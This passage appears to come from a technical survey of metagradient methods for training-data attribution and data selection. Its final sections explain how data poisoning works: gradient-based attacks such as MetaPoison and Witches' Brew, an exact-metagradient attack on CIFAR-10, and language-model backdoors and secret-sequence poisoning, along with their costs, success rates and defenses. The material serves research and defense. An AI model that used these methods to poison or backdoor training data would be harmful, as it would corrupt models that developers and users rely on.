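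The experiments were small, with 1,000 training images per stage in the photograph and X-ray tests. The models for all three datasets in the table had already been pretrained, and the researchers didn't score that earlier training. Recording the run took three to six times as long as ordinary training for the photograph models, but the overhead was only 10 to 20 percent for language models fine-tuned with LoRA. Zhang and colleagues leave large-scale models as an open question and warn against treating the scores as definitive evidence of fault.

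### Why the shares of two stages need not add up

Even perfect estimates of the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning data might not show how to divide credit between them. Bao and colleagues measured how often the correct answer to a factual question was among a model's top three guesses. Fine-tuning raised the rate for BLOOM-560m from 5 to 46 percent. When the model had to fill in the missing word in a sentence from an encyclopedia, the rate barely changed, from 25 to 26 percent. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model little about the facts but helped it use what it had learned in pretraining to answer questions.

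The other two cases would require training without pretraining, so the first two values here are invented:

| Stages in the run | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 1% |
| Pretraining only | 5% |
| Both | 46% |

Skipping fine-tuning lowers the model's score by 41 points, and skipping pretraining lowers it by 45. These effects add up to 86 points, although full training gained only 46, because both include the same 40 points that the model gains only when it has both stages.

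The opposite can also happen. Two stages that teach the same thing can both get a score near zero, like near-copies of a passage.

The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging over the orders in which the stages could be added. Pretraining contributes 5 points if it comes first and 45 if it comes second, for an average of 25. Fine-tuning averages 21, which brings the total to 46. But this split is only a convention for dividing a joint effect, and computing it requires results for all four cases. The estimator of Zhang and colleagues can't represent the joint effect, because its score for two stages together is always the sum of their separate scores.

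### When the model generates its own later data

All these methods assume that removing an example from one stage leaves the data in later stages unchanged. This assumption fails when a later stage uses reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own responses and the rewards they receive. Removing an earlier example, whether from pretraining or from reinforcement learning itself, changes the model's responses and therefore the data it trains on next.

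*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals for this situation. The first trains the changed model on the data the original model collected. Rege calls this replay, but the term does not refer here to a backward pass through training. The second lets the changed model collect its own data from that point on.

Suppose a learner chooses between two slot machines, A and B. It starts with estimated payouts of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, always plays the machine with the higher estimate, and then moves that estimate halfway to the actual payout. A pays 0.2 and B pays 1. In the first round the learner plays A, and its estimate for A falls to 0.55. So it plays B in the second round, and its estimate for B rises to 0.8. The query is the loss on B's payout, ½(0.8 − 1)² = 0.02.

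| Counterfactual without the first update | Second round | Estimate for B | Loss | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed log | B, as recorded | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0 |
| New data | A | 0.6 | 0.08 | +0.06 |

The learner tried B because the result from A was disappointing, but when the log is held fixed, that result has no effect on what the learner learns about B.

Rege gives a general formula for the difference. For a small change in one observation's weight, the full effect is the expected effect on a fixed log plus

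Σ (change in the probability of a future) × (final result in that future)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of later data. In ordinary training on a fixed dataset, the model can't change these probabilities, so the extra term is zero. The term can also reverse the sign of an effect. Rege proves that in some two-round problems like this one, but with random choices and rewards, the expected fixed-log effect is negative and the full effect is positive. The paper's informal explanation is that a reward of zero steers the learner toward the better option. That doesn't fit the paper's own example, in which a reward of zero leaves the learner unchanged.

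Exact metagradients don't remove this gap if they treat the recorded responses as fixed. Rege shows that the gap can remain even if we know the original probability of every future and the outcome of training the changed model on each one, because two environments can match on all of this and still respond differently to the changed model.

We can calculate the full effect from logged data if the learner influences the future only through its actions and we know the probabilities of those actions. We weight each logged future by the probability of its actions under the changed learner divided by their probability under the original one. This works only if the original learner had some chance of taking every action that the changed one might take.

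Reinforcement learning for a language model with fixed prompts and an automatic grader seems to meet the first condition, because only the responses depend on the model. But a few logs with very large weights could dominate the estimate. For example, if the changed model were 1 percent more likely to give each of 1,000 logged responses, the weight for that log would be about 21,000.

A fixed log can still be a good approximation. For random choices between two options, Rege proves that the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the learner never becomes nearly certain of either option. A compromise is to let the changed learner affect which data it collects for the next L rounds, after which the data follow their original probabilities. Setting L to 0 gives the expected fixed-log effect, and setting it to the number of remaining rounds gives the full effect. The error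 comes entirely from rounds after the first L, so a small L is enough if changes to the learner fade quickly.

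## Learning which data to train on

A developer can also use metagradients to decide how to change the training data. The developer collects a small target set of examples that the model should do well on, then trains a model. The metagradient of the loss on the target set shows which training examples to weight more and which to weight less. The developer adjusts these example weights, trains again and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues, who introduced REPLAY to compute these gradients, call this metagradient descent.

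Learning which data to train on requires a less accurate metagradient than predicting the effect of a deletion does. The direction of each change matters more than its size, and each cycle trains a new model and computes a new metagradient from it, so later cycles can correct earlier mistakes.

### One outer step

Engstrom and colleagues adjust how many copies of each example the training set contains. The number of copies is a whole number, so the target loss has no derivative with respect to it. They get around this by adding a continuous weight at a single training step. One cycle, or outer step, works as follows:

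1. Build a training set with the current number of copies of each candidate, shuffle it and train a model from scratch.
2. At one chosen step k, add Σ zᵢL(xᵢ, θ) to the batch loss. The sum covers all the candidates, and every zᵢ is 0, so the extra term doesn't change the run.
3. Compute the metagradient of the target loss with respect to each zᵢ.
4. Pick a random fraction of the candidates. Add a copy of each one with a negative metagradient, and remove a copy of each one with a positive metagradient, unless it already has none.

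A negative metagradient means that giving the example slightly more weight at step k would have lowered the target loss. Candidates with no copies in the training set also get a metagradient, so an example can return after an earlier update to the dataset has removed it. The example weights enter training only at step k, so the backward pass only has to run from the end of training back to that step.

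For example, suppose the earlier one-parameter model starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and trains on 0, 2 and 6, in that order. It ends at 3.5. The target is 5, which gives a target loss of 1.125. The extra weights enter at the last step, and the developer updates all three candidates:

| Candidate | Copies | Metagradient | New number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.75 | 2 |
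| 6 | 1 | −3.75 | 2 |

Training on 2, 2, 6 and 6 ends at 4.875 and lowers the target loss to 0.008. In the next outer step, the metagradient of the 2 is +0.11, so the developer would now remove a copy. The best number of copies depends on the rest of the training set, so one round of scoring isn't enough.

The method changes the data for the whole run based on one late step. An example's influence can change sign during training, so a late measurement could undervalue data that helps early on. Engstrom and colleagues chose the step partly to make the metagradient smooth, and they don't test whether different data would be better at different times.

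### Selecting captions and instructions

Engstrom and colleagues first tested the method on DataComp-small, a competition in which entrants choose training data from a pool of 12.8 million captioned images. The organizers' fixed procedure trains a CLIP model on the chosen data and averages its scores on 38 tasks. About a fifth of the images were no longer online, so the researchers selected from the rest.

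Each model trained for 3,125 steps, and the researchers introduced the extra weights at step 2,800. They divided the pool into eight parts and updated one part per outer step. The training set tended to grow, because a negative metagradient always adds a copy of an example, while a positive one removes a copy only if the set contains one. After some time, they therefore fixed the size of each part, adding copies of the examples with the most negative metagradients and removing copies of those with the most positive.

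The selected data beat the previous leader, EcoDatum, by about as much as EcoDatum beat randomly chosen data. The method overtook EcoDatum after only a few outer steps. However, the target set came from the training data of 27 of the 38 evaluation tasks. The test images were separate, but the method had detailed information about what the competition would measure. A developer who wants a good general-purpose model may have no such target set.

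The second test used a pool of 270,679 instructions with answers to fine-tune Gemma-2B with LoRA. The two targets were MMLU and BBH, a set of 23 reasoning tasks. The baselines were training on all the data and selecting data with LESS, the one-step method adapted to Adam.

| Training data | BBH accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of the pool | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
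| Selected by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The BBH test has 920 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence. The MMLU result is more reliable because that test has 18,721 questions, but the gain over LESS is only 0.7 points.

### A model that scores data: DataRater

Learning a separate count for each example is impractical for a pretraining dataset with billions of passages, and the counts can't be applied to new text. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a transformer with 50 million parameters to score any passage. Metagradients update these parameters, so the model has to learn which properties of a passage predict its usefulness.

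During this training, the scorer rates every passage in a batch, and a softmax turns the ratings into weights that sum to 1. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model trains on the weighted batch for two updates. The researchers measure its loss on held-out text and differentiate through those two updates to improve the scorer. They average the results over eight language models with 400 million parameters, and restart these models periodically so that the scorer is trained on models at different stages of learning.

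Differentiating through two updates takes far less memory than differentiating through a whole run, but it leaves out how later training changes a passage's effect. Calian and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight updates and found that two worked about as well as four or eight. This is only limited evidence that long horizons are unnecessary, because eight updates are a tiny part of a run with tens of thousands.

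To filter data, the developer discards the lowest-rated passages in each batch. If the developer discards 75 percent, they must score 1,024 passages to get a training batch of 256. Calian and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each of three datasets: the Pile, the web collection C4, and a less filtered version of C4. The held-out text came from the same dataset as the training text, so the goal was to learn the whole dataset faster by training on its most useful parts. These are the results for models with 1 billion parameters. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

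| Dataset | Share discarded | Held-out loss, unfiltered and filtered | Wikipedia loss, unfiltered and filtered | HellaSwag accuracy, unfiltered and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 2.08, 2.03 | 2.35, 2.24 | 41.5%, 46.2% |
| Less filtered C4 | 50% | 1.64, 1.59 | 3.01, 2.99 | 35.0%, 36.9% |
| C4 | 10% | 2.64, 2.63 | 2.95, 2.97 | 50.3%, 50.8% |

The scorer helped most on the Pile and hardly at all on C4, which had already been through strict filters. It gave low ratings to text with scanning errors, broken character encodings, long tables of numbers and private security keys. A person would also remove most of this text.

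### Differentiating through segments

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a compromise between differentiating through two updates and differentiating through a whole run. They divide training into K equal segments. After each segment, they measure the target loss, differentiate through that segment alone, adjust the data weights and continue training from the same point. A pass through the data then gives K adjustments instead of one. With K = 1, this is ordinary metagradient descent, and with K equal to the number of training steps, it differentiates through one update at a time. They mostly used 10 or 20 segments.

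A segment of a hundred updates still leaves out later training, but it captures much more than a single update does. In their experiments, very short segments performed much worse. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the DataRater result. A short segment may be enough for a scorer to learn to recognize broken text, whereas finding the data that suits a specialized target may require a longer one.

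Driss and colleagues keep all the data and use the continuous weights directly in the training loss. They tested this on reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The base model was Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and the main training set was 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people compare language models. One target set had 6,796 comparisons of answers in science, mathematics and coding, labeled by qualified people or checked for correctness.

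Without weights, the loss on separate comparisons from the same fields was 0.663. A model that assigned both answers equal probability would have a loss of 0.693, so the original model had learned little that applied to these fields. The learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557. In a test against methods that score the data once and keep the highest-scoring part, the learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, and TRAK, the strongest alternative, gave 0.619.

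Selection based on a single round of scores sometimes failed badly. Using TracIn to select the best-scoring tenth of the data raised the loss to 1.74. People had preferred the shorter answer in 81 percent of the selected comparisons, compared with 40 percent in the full set. Driss and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to judge answers by length, though they didn't test this directly.

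The weights also helped with data of mixed quality. Without them, adding 110,000 comparisons labeled by Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 labeled by humans produced a slightly worse model than training on the human comparisons alone. With learned weights, the mixture gave the best result. Optimization lowered the weights of 10,000 added comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users.

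The target can also be a measure that is hard to train on directly. Arena ranks language models by how often people prefer their answers, and a good reward model should reproduce that ranking. Training a reward model directly on a smooth version of the rank correlation with Arena gave a correlation of 0.325, compared with 0.541 for ordinary training. Using the same measure only to choose the data weights raised the correlation to 0.625.

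For large or growing datasets, Driss and colleagues replace the separate weights with a formula:

w = log(1 + exp(a · φ + b))

Here φ is a list of 4,608 numbers that a fixed embedding model computes from the question and the two answers. Multiplying the metagradient with respect to each weight by the derivative of the formula gives the update for a and b. The formula has 4,609 parameters regardless of dataset size, and it can assign a weight to a new example without computing another metagradient. On about 45,000 comparisons, it did about as well as using a separate weight for each comparison.

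### Training a model to write the data

Selection can only use data that already exists. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, used metagradients to train a language model that writes the data. Rewarding the writer, or generator, only for the final quality of a trained model would give a single reward per training run. A metagradient gives a separate reward for every text:

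1. The generator paraphrases a batch of Wikipedia articles.
2. A second model, the target model, trains on the paraphrases, each with a weight of 1.
3. The researchers compute the metagradient of a chosen measure with respect to each weight.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes paraphrases with high metagradients more likely, and the target model returns to its starting point.

The researchers chose strange goals to test how precisely they could control the result. In one experiment, they tried to make the weight changes in GPT-2's final layer form a QR code. The pattern covered a 21 × 21 corner of the layer's weight matrix, with each square black or white depending on whether its weight rose or fell. Each of the 200 generator updates used 98,304 paraphrases and 96 training steps of GPT-2. Ordinary training on the finished paraphrases then produced a code that a phone could scan. They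 ran this experiment only once.

A closer study of the method used a smaller image of the number 67. Only a generator trained through 96 Adam steps produced all 42 squares correctly, and it did so on its second attempt. Results were generally worse with 8 steps or 1, and the method failed when SGD replaced Adam.

Other goals made the generated text easier to interpret. When the measure was the target model's loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian text, the generator learned to paraphrase English articles in that language, although its prompt never mentioned translation. In another experiment, it learned to write a particular 32-character identifier. Both experiments differentiated through a single training step. With SGD, the metagradient then reduces to the inner product of two gradients, and this simpler reward didn't work reliably. Like the attribution tests under AdamW, these results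 suggest that the optimizer matters even over very few training steps.

Thrush and colleagues prove that their updates approximate the ideal ones, but the proof assumes SGD, which failed in practice. One term of its error bound also grows with the square root of the learning rate times the number of steps, so the guarantee is strongest for short runs.

### Overfitting to the target set

Hundreds of thousands of adjustable weights can easily overfit a small target set. In the Gemma experiments, the researchers adjusted 270,679 counts using only 57 target examples for MMLU and 23 for BBH. The gap between target loss and validation loss widened as the optimization continued. Driss and colleagues saw the same problem with a target set of 3,000 expert-level comparisons. The first few adjustments lowered the loss on test data, but later ones mainly fitted the target set.

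The remedy in both cases was to stop early. Engstrom and colleagues also used a different random part of the target set at each outer step. Early stopping needs additional examples for validation, though, and BBH had only 46, so they made the final choice using accuracy on all the available examples, including those they had optimized on. The gains on separate test questions show that overfitting didn't cancel the benefit, but such small sets make overfitting hard to measure.

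Even when target data is scarce, using some of it to adjust the weights on the training data can work better than training on all of it. Driss and colleagues set aside 250 science and coding comparisons for adjusting the weights and added the rest to the training data. This gave a lower test loss than training on all the comparisons, regardless of how many were available.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument based on linear regression. If the source data has misleading labels, a few target examples can be enough to pick out a good subset of it, even when they are too few to correct the errors by fine-tuning. As the source data grows, the error from choosing the best subset approaches zero, while the error from fine-tuning does not. The argument assumes a perfect search over subsets. It also assumes that the useful information lies in just two features, which is why searching many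 subsets doesn't lead to overfitting.

DataRater mostly avoids this problem because its held-out text is plentiful and comes from the training dataset. But that text may be the wrong target. The Pile is more than 97 percent English, and the scorer gave low ratings to some text in other languages. Calian and colleagues warn that a scorer can amplify biases in the held-out data in this way.

### Computing costs and simpler filters

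Each outer step on DataComp includes a complete training run and the backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that metagradients also need higher-precision arithmetic and can't yet use much of the software that speeds up ordinary training. Simple filters need only one pass through the data.

Calian and colleagues reply that a scorer can serve many training runs. Training a scorer takes about 58 percent of the computation needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model. In the best case, using filtered data then saved 47 percent of the computation for a training run, after subtracting the computation needed to score the data. At that rate, a developer would have to train at least two such models to save computation overall. On C4, models trained on filtered data never matched the unfiltered model on some measures, so there was no saving on those measures.

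The two versions of C4 allow a more direct comparison between DataRater and simple filters. C4 was filtered with hand-written rules, such as removing lines without final punctuation. In the table above, training on the less filtered version gives a HellaSwag accuracy of 35.0 percent, which DataRater raises to 36.9 percent. Training on C4 without a scorer gives 50.3 percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair because HellaSwag wasn't DataRater's objective, but it suggests that developers should use simple rules first and a learned scorer afterwards, if at all.

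Driss and colleagues compared their method with other attribution methods rather than with hand-written rules. On 77,000 comparisons, the learned weights gave lower losses than methods that score data once, but only after four passes and 58 GPU-hours, which was more computation than those methods needed. Segments allow more adjustments during a pass but don't reduce the computation it requires.

### Using the weights for other runs and larger models

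Reusing weights is the main way to justify the compute spent learning them, but *MathaMAGICal* found that accurate scores for individual blocks of text hardly carried over to runs with a different seed or optimizer. If the same were true of learned weights, they would be of little use outside the run that produced them.

The selection experiments are more encouraging. Calian and colleagues used scorers trained with 400-million-parameter models to filter data for models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. Filtering improved 73 of 84 results across the datasets, model sizes and measures. The best share of data to discard was the same at every model size, so a developer can find it with the smallest model.

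The benefit changed with model size, though. On the Pile, filtering lowered held-out loss by 0.23 for the smallest model and by 0.05 for the largest, while the gain in HellaSwag accuracy rose from 0.5 to 4.7 points. Extrapolating the benefit to much larger models is therefore risky, even if the scorer still helps.

Driss and colleagues learned weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them unchanged for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both the separate weights and the formula improved the results at every size. The formula also helped on the full set of human comparisons, which is about 3.5 times as large as the set used to learn it. This is a fairly easy test, because the models all belong to the Qwen2.5 family and the original training data included 5,000 examples from the target fields, so a rule that simply recognized science and coding questions would have helped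 every model.

These results don't necessarily contradict *MathaMAGICal*, which also found that differences between broad types of text were more stable than individual blocks' scores. A scorer or formula has to rely on such broad differences, and errors specific to one run partly average out over many examples. This explanation is less convincing for the separate weights, which also transferred. Repeated adjustments may have averaged out some of their errors, or the weights may mostly reflect lasting properties of the examples, such as their subject or a wrong label.

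Generated data can also transfer to longer training runs and to a different model. Thrush and colleagues optimized the text from their language generators for a single training step. Llama 3.2 Instruct did well on the corresponding language tests after training on 10 million tokens of this text, far more than one step uses. So did the base version of Llama 3.2, which they had not used to train the generators.

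## Data poisoning through the victim's training

A metagradient shows how to change training data so that a model improves, and an attacker can follow it in the opposite direction. In data poisoning, the attacker alters part of a training set so that a victim who trains on it gets a model that misbehaves. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computers. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) points out that it can be enough to put manipulated images on the web and wait for someone to collect them.

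### An optimization problem with training inside it

The attacker faces a two-level problem. On the inner level, the victim's training turns a dataset D into parameters θ(D). On the outer level, the attacker tries to

choose altered data D′ to maximize V(θ(D′))

where V measures what the attacker wants from the trained model, such as a high loss on new images. The attacker can usually alter only a small share of the examples.

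The altered data affect V only through training, so the gradient of V with respect to them is a metagradient. The attacker differentiates with respect to an example's content, such as the pixels of an image, instead of the example's weight.

The earlier one-parameter model, which starts at 0 and moves halfway to each training number, shows why the trajectory matters. Suppose it trains on 2 and 6, and the attacker can replace the 2 with any number a from 0 to 10. The attacker wants a high loss on a query at 5.

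| Victim's training | Final parameter | Loss with a = 2 | Loss with a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first, then 6 | 3 + 0.25a | 1.125 | 2 |
| 6 first, then a | 1.5 + 0.5a | 3.125 | 6.125 |
| To convergence | 3 + 0.5a | 0.5 | 2 |

Lowering *a* does damage in all three cases, but in the short runs it moves the parameter twice as far if the victim uses *a* last. An attacker rarely knows the order, so a practical attack has to work for many possible runs.

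Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, distinguish availability attacks, which disrupt a system's normal operation, from integrity attacks, which leave it working normally apart from the errors the attacker wants. An attack that lowers overall accuracy must spoil predictions on thousands of images the attacker has never seen, while a targeted attack may only have to change the prediction for one chosen image. The targeted attack is also harder to notice, because accuracy on other images stays about the same.

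### Tracing the victim's training backward

Early gradient-based attacks worked on models such as support vector machines and logistic regression. Like the classical influence function, they assumed that training had reached an optimum, so they were poorly suited to neural networks.

Muñoz-González and colleagues instead differentiated through a limited number of training steps. Like Maclaurin and colleagues, they ran the updates in reverse to avoid storing every step. They used plain gradient descent, which Engstrom and colleagues say isn't reversible, so the recovered trajectory was probably approximate.

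The attack considerably increased the error of simple models. When the attacker controlled 15 percent of a spam filter's training data, the error rose to as much as 30 percent for two linear classifiers and to 25 percent for a network with ten hidden units. In another test, the attacker tried to make logistic regression misclassify handwritten 8s as 3s. Poisoning less than 4 percent of the data raised the error on 8s from about 20 to 50 percent and hardly changed the error on most other digits.

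The attack did not significantly increase the error of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters when it added ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones. The same number of poisoned images raised the error of logistic regression from 2 to 4.3 percent. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, but they hadn't tested this thoroughly. Later attacks showed that deep networks were more vulnerable than this experiment indicated.

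### Looking only two steps ahead

MetaPoison was designed for targeted attacks, such as making a network label a particular photograph of a parrot as a dog. The altered training images look normal and keep their correct labels, so a person checking the data would probably accept them.

The attacker doesn't know the victim's initial parameters or batch order. Huang and colleagues found that images optimized against a single network failed to influence newly initialized ones. They therefore differentiated through only two training steps and averaged the result over 24 networks at different stages of training.

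They give two reasons for looking only a few training steps ahead. Earlier research suggests that the nearest steps account for most of the gradient, while numerical errors grow with each additional step. A short horizon also makes the attack less likely to overfit to one training run. An attacker who needs to affect an unknown run may therefore do better with a rough gradient averaged over many models than with an exact gradient for one.

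This worked on networks that the victim trained from scratch, which earlier attacks with correctly labeled images had not achieved. But it took a lot of computation. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), who include several of MetaPoison's developers, estimate that one attack takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training:

| Part of the attack | Epochs |
|---|---|
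| 60 rounds × 24 networks × 6 epochs of computation | 8,640 |
| Training the 24 networks to different stages beforehand | 253 |
| Total | 8,893 |

Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poisoned image. An epoch is also one forward and backward pass per image, so their count is fairly close to the count in epochs. The count in epochs, which is higher, also includes the preliminary training and an additional update of each network in every round.

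On CIFAR-10, altering 500 images took about six GPU-hours, which is feasible for many attackers. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images, Geiping and colleagues estimate that the same method would take over 500 GPU-days.

### Matching gradients without unrolling

*Witches' Brew* matches gradients instead of differentiating through training steps. If an attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the model toward the wrong answer. To imitate that push, the attack makes small changes to other images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabeled target's gradient.

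The calculation uses a single trained network with fixed parameters. In effect, it replaces the whole training trajectory with an inner product of gradients, which TracIn also uses for attribution. It took less than four GPU-hours on ImageNet.

Geiping and colleagues prove that the victim's training will lower the attacker's loss if the two gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. The attack aligns them at only one set of parameters, so the alignment isn't guaranteed to last through a new training run. But in an experiment with a poisoned ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training, while for a network trained on clean data it turned negative after the first phase.

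On CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the images altered, gradient matching succeeded in 90 percent of attacks on ResNet-18, compared with 42.5 percent for MetaPoison. On ImageNet, altering 0.05 percent of the images produced an 80 percent success rate. But success depended heavily on the architecture. In a standard benchmark, images designed with a ResNet-18 fooled 45 percent of the ResNet-18 victims but only 8 percent of the VGG11 victims. Designing the images with several architectures raised the rate for VGG11 to 35 percent.

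### Lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10

Gradient matching uses an approximation so that it can scale to larger datasets. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues instead used exact metagradients on a small dataset. They also tried to do something harder, which was to lower a network's accuracy on all kinds of test images.

The attacker knows the full training set and the victim's training procedure, and has 10,000 other images for measuring the damage. The attacker doesn't know the test images and can't choose which training examples to alter, but can change the pixels and labels of those examples. The altered images need valid pixel values but don't have to look natural.

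The attacker altered 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, or 2.5 percent:

| Attack | Victim's training | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metagradients | Smooth version | 92.4% | 78% |
| Metagradients | Ordinary version | 92.8% | 82.6% |
| Gradient Cancelling, the best earlier attack | Smooth version | 92.4% | Less than 1 point lower |

Accuracy falls by about 14 points, nearly six times the share of altered data. This leaves the network less accurate than a single-layer network trained on clean images, which reaches 83 percent. The result also doesn't depend on one favorable training run, because the researchers trained a new model from random parameters on reshuffled data after each round of changes.

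Gradient Cancelling first finds parameters that perform badly but lie close to those of a normal model, then alters the data so that the training gradient at those parameters is almost zero. Training could therefore stop at those parameters, but a run that starts from random ones may never reach them. This may explain part of the difference between the two attacks, though the test conditions also mattered. The original Gradient Cancelling paper reported a larger drop, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their requirement that pixel values be valid.

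An attacker can't make the victim use a metasmooth training procedure, so the researchers computed the poisoned images with the smooth version and gave them to a victim who used the ordinary one. Accuracy still fell by 10.2 points, about 70 percent of the original drop. The attacker evidently needs smooth training to design the attack, but the victim doesn't have to use it. Both versions used the same dataset and closely related training recipes, so this doesn't show how well the attack would transfer to a very different network.

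### From small images to large language models

The CIFAR-10 result shows that a deep network's overall accuracy can be much more fragile than earlier attacks suggested, but it is weak evidence about large language models.

An outsider would be unlikely to control 2.5 percent of a pretraining dataset, or 25 billion tokens out of a trillion. The attacker would also need to know most of the remaining data and the training recipe. Each round of the attack requires a complete training run and a backward pass, which would take enormous computation for a large model. In *MathaMAGICal*, exact metagradients failed over the full training run of even a small language model. Text is also harder to alter than images because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts.

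Thrush and colleagues avoided this last problem by training a generator to write the text. But the generator wrote all the data for that stage of training, so their experiments don't show what an attacker could do who controlled only a small share of it.

In 2026, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues tested in *Infusion* whether classical influence functions could replace metagradients. They used influence functions with EK-FAC to choose and alter 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The probability of the chosen class rose in all 2,000 targeted attacks, and the share of cases in which it was the model's top prediction rose from 10 to 37 percent. The starting share was 10 percent because the ten classes tried for each image included the one the model already predicted. The victim retrained for only the last epoch, which is much easier to influence than a full run. The attack could transfer between two architectures,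 but only weakly.

The results for language models were more limited. In one experiment, the researchers altered the model's internal representation of the text, which a real attacker couldn't do by editing documents. In another, on a small model trained on simple stories, they edited actual tokens and shifted some predictions. They conclude that the method works best at strengthening behavior the model has already learned. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) says its reliable effects are confined to images, and that the effects on transformers and language models fade with longer training.

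*Winter Soldier* (2025) uses gradient matching in language-model pretraining to make a model learn a secret sequence that the poisoned text doesn't contain.

Metagradients are difficult to compute for a large model, which is a reason to doubt attacks that rely on them, but large models can still be poisoned in other ways. Rosser and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning as little as 0.001 percent of the training data planted backdoors that survived later alignment training. Attacks of this kind often insert explicit examples of the unwanted behavior and don't need metagradients.

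### Defenses

A developer with a trusted validation set would notice a drop in accuracy from 92 to 78 percent, but would still have to find the images responsible. A targeted attack causes no such drop, so the developer could miss it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defenses by when they act: filtering the data before training, limiting the effect of suspicious examples during training, and detecting or repairing a poisoned model afterward.

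Filters did hardly better than guessing at picking out the poisoned images in *Witches' Brew*, because those images were distributed much like clean ones in the network's internal representation. Rosser and colleagues warn that text filters may also miss poisoned documents, because the documents don't have to resemble the behavior they cause.

Random cropping and flipping during training, which many developers use anyway, lowered the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 100 to 32.5 percent. When the attacker planned for these changes in advance, the success rate rose back to 91 percent. A defense can therefore look effective only because the attack wasn't designed to overcome it.

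Differentially private training protects more generally, because it limits how much any one example can affect the model and adds noise to the gradients. Geiping and colleagues found that it was the only existing defense that worked even partially against their attack, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15 percent lowered validation accuracy by more than 20 percent.

Attribution could also help after an attack, by tracing a suspicious prediction back to the data that caused it. *Delta-Influence* reports that EK-FAC influence functions and TRAK often fail at this, and proposes a method designed to find poisoned examples. Standard methods for removing the influence of training data often struggle when the developer has identified only some of the poisoned examples.
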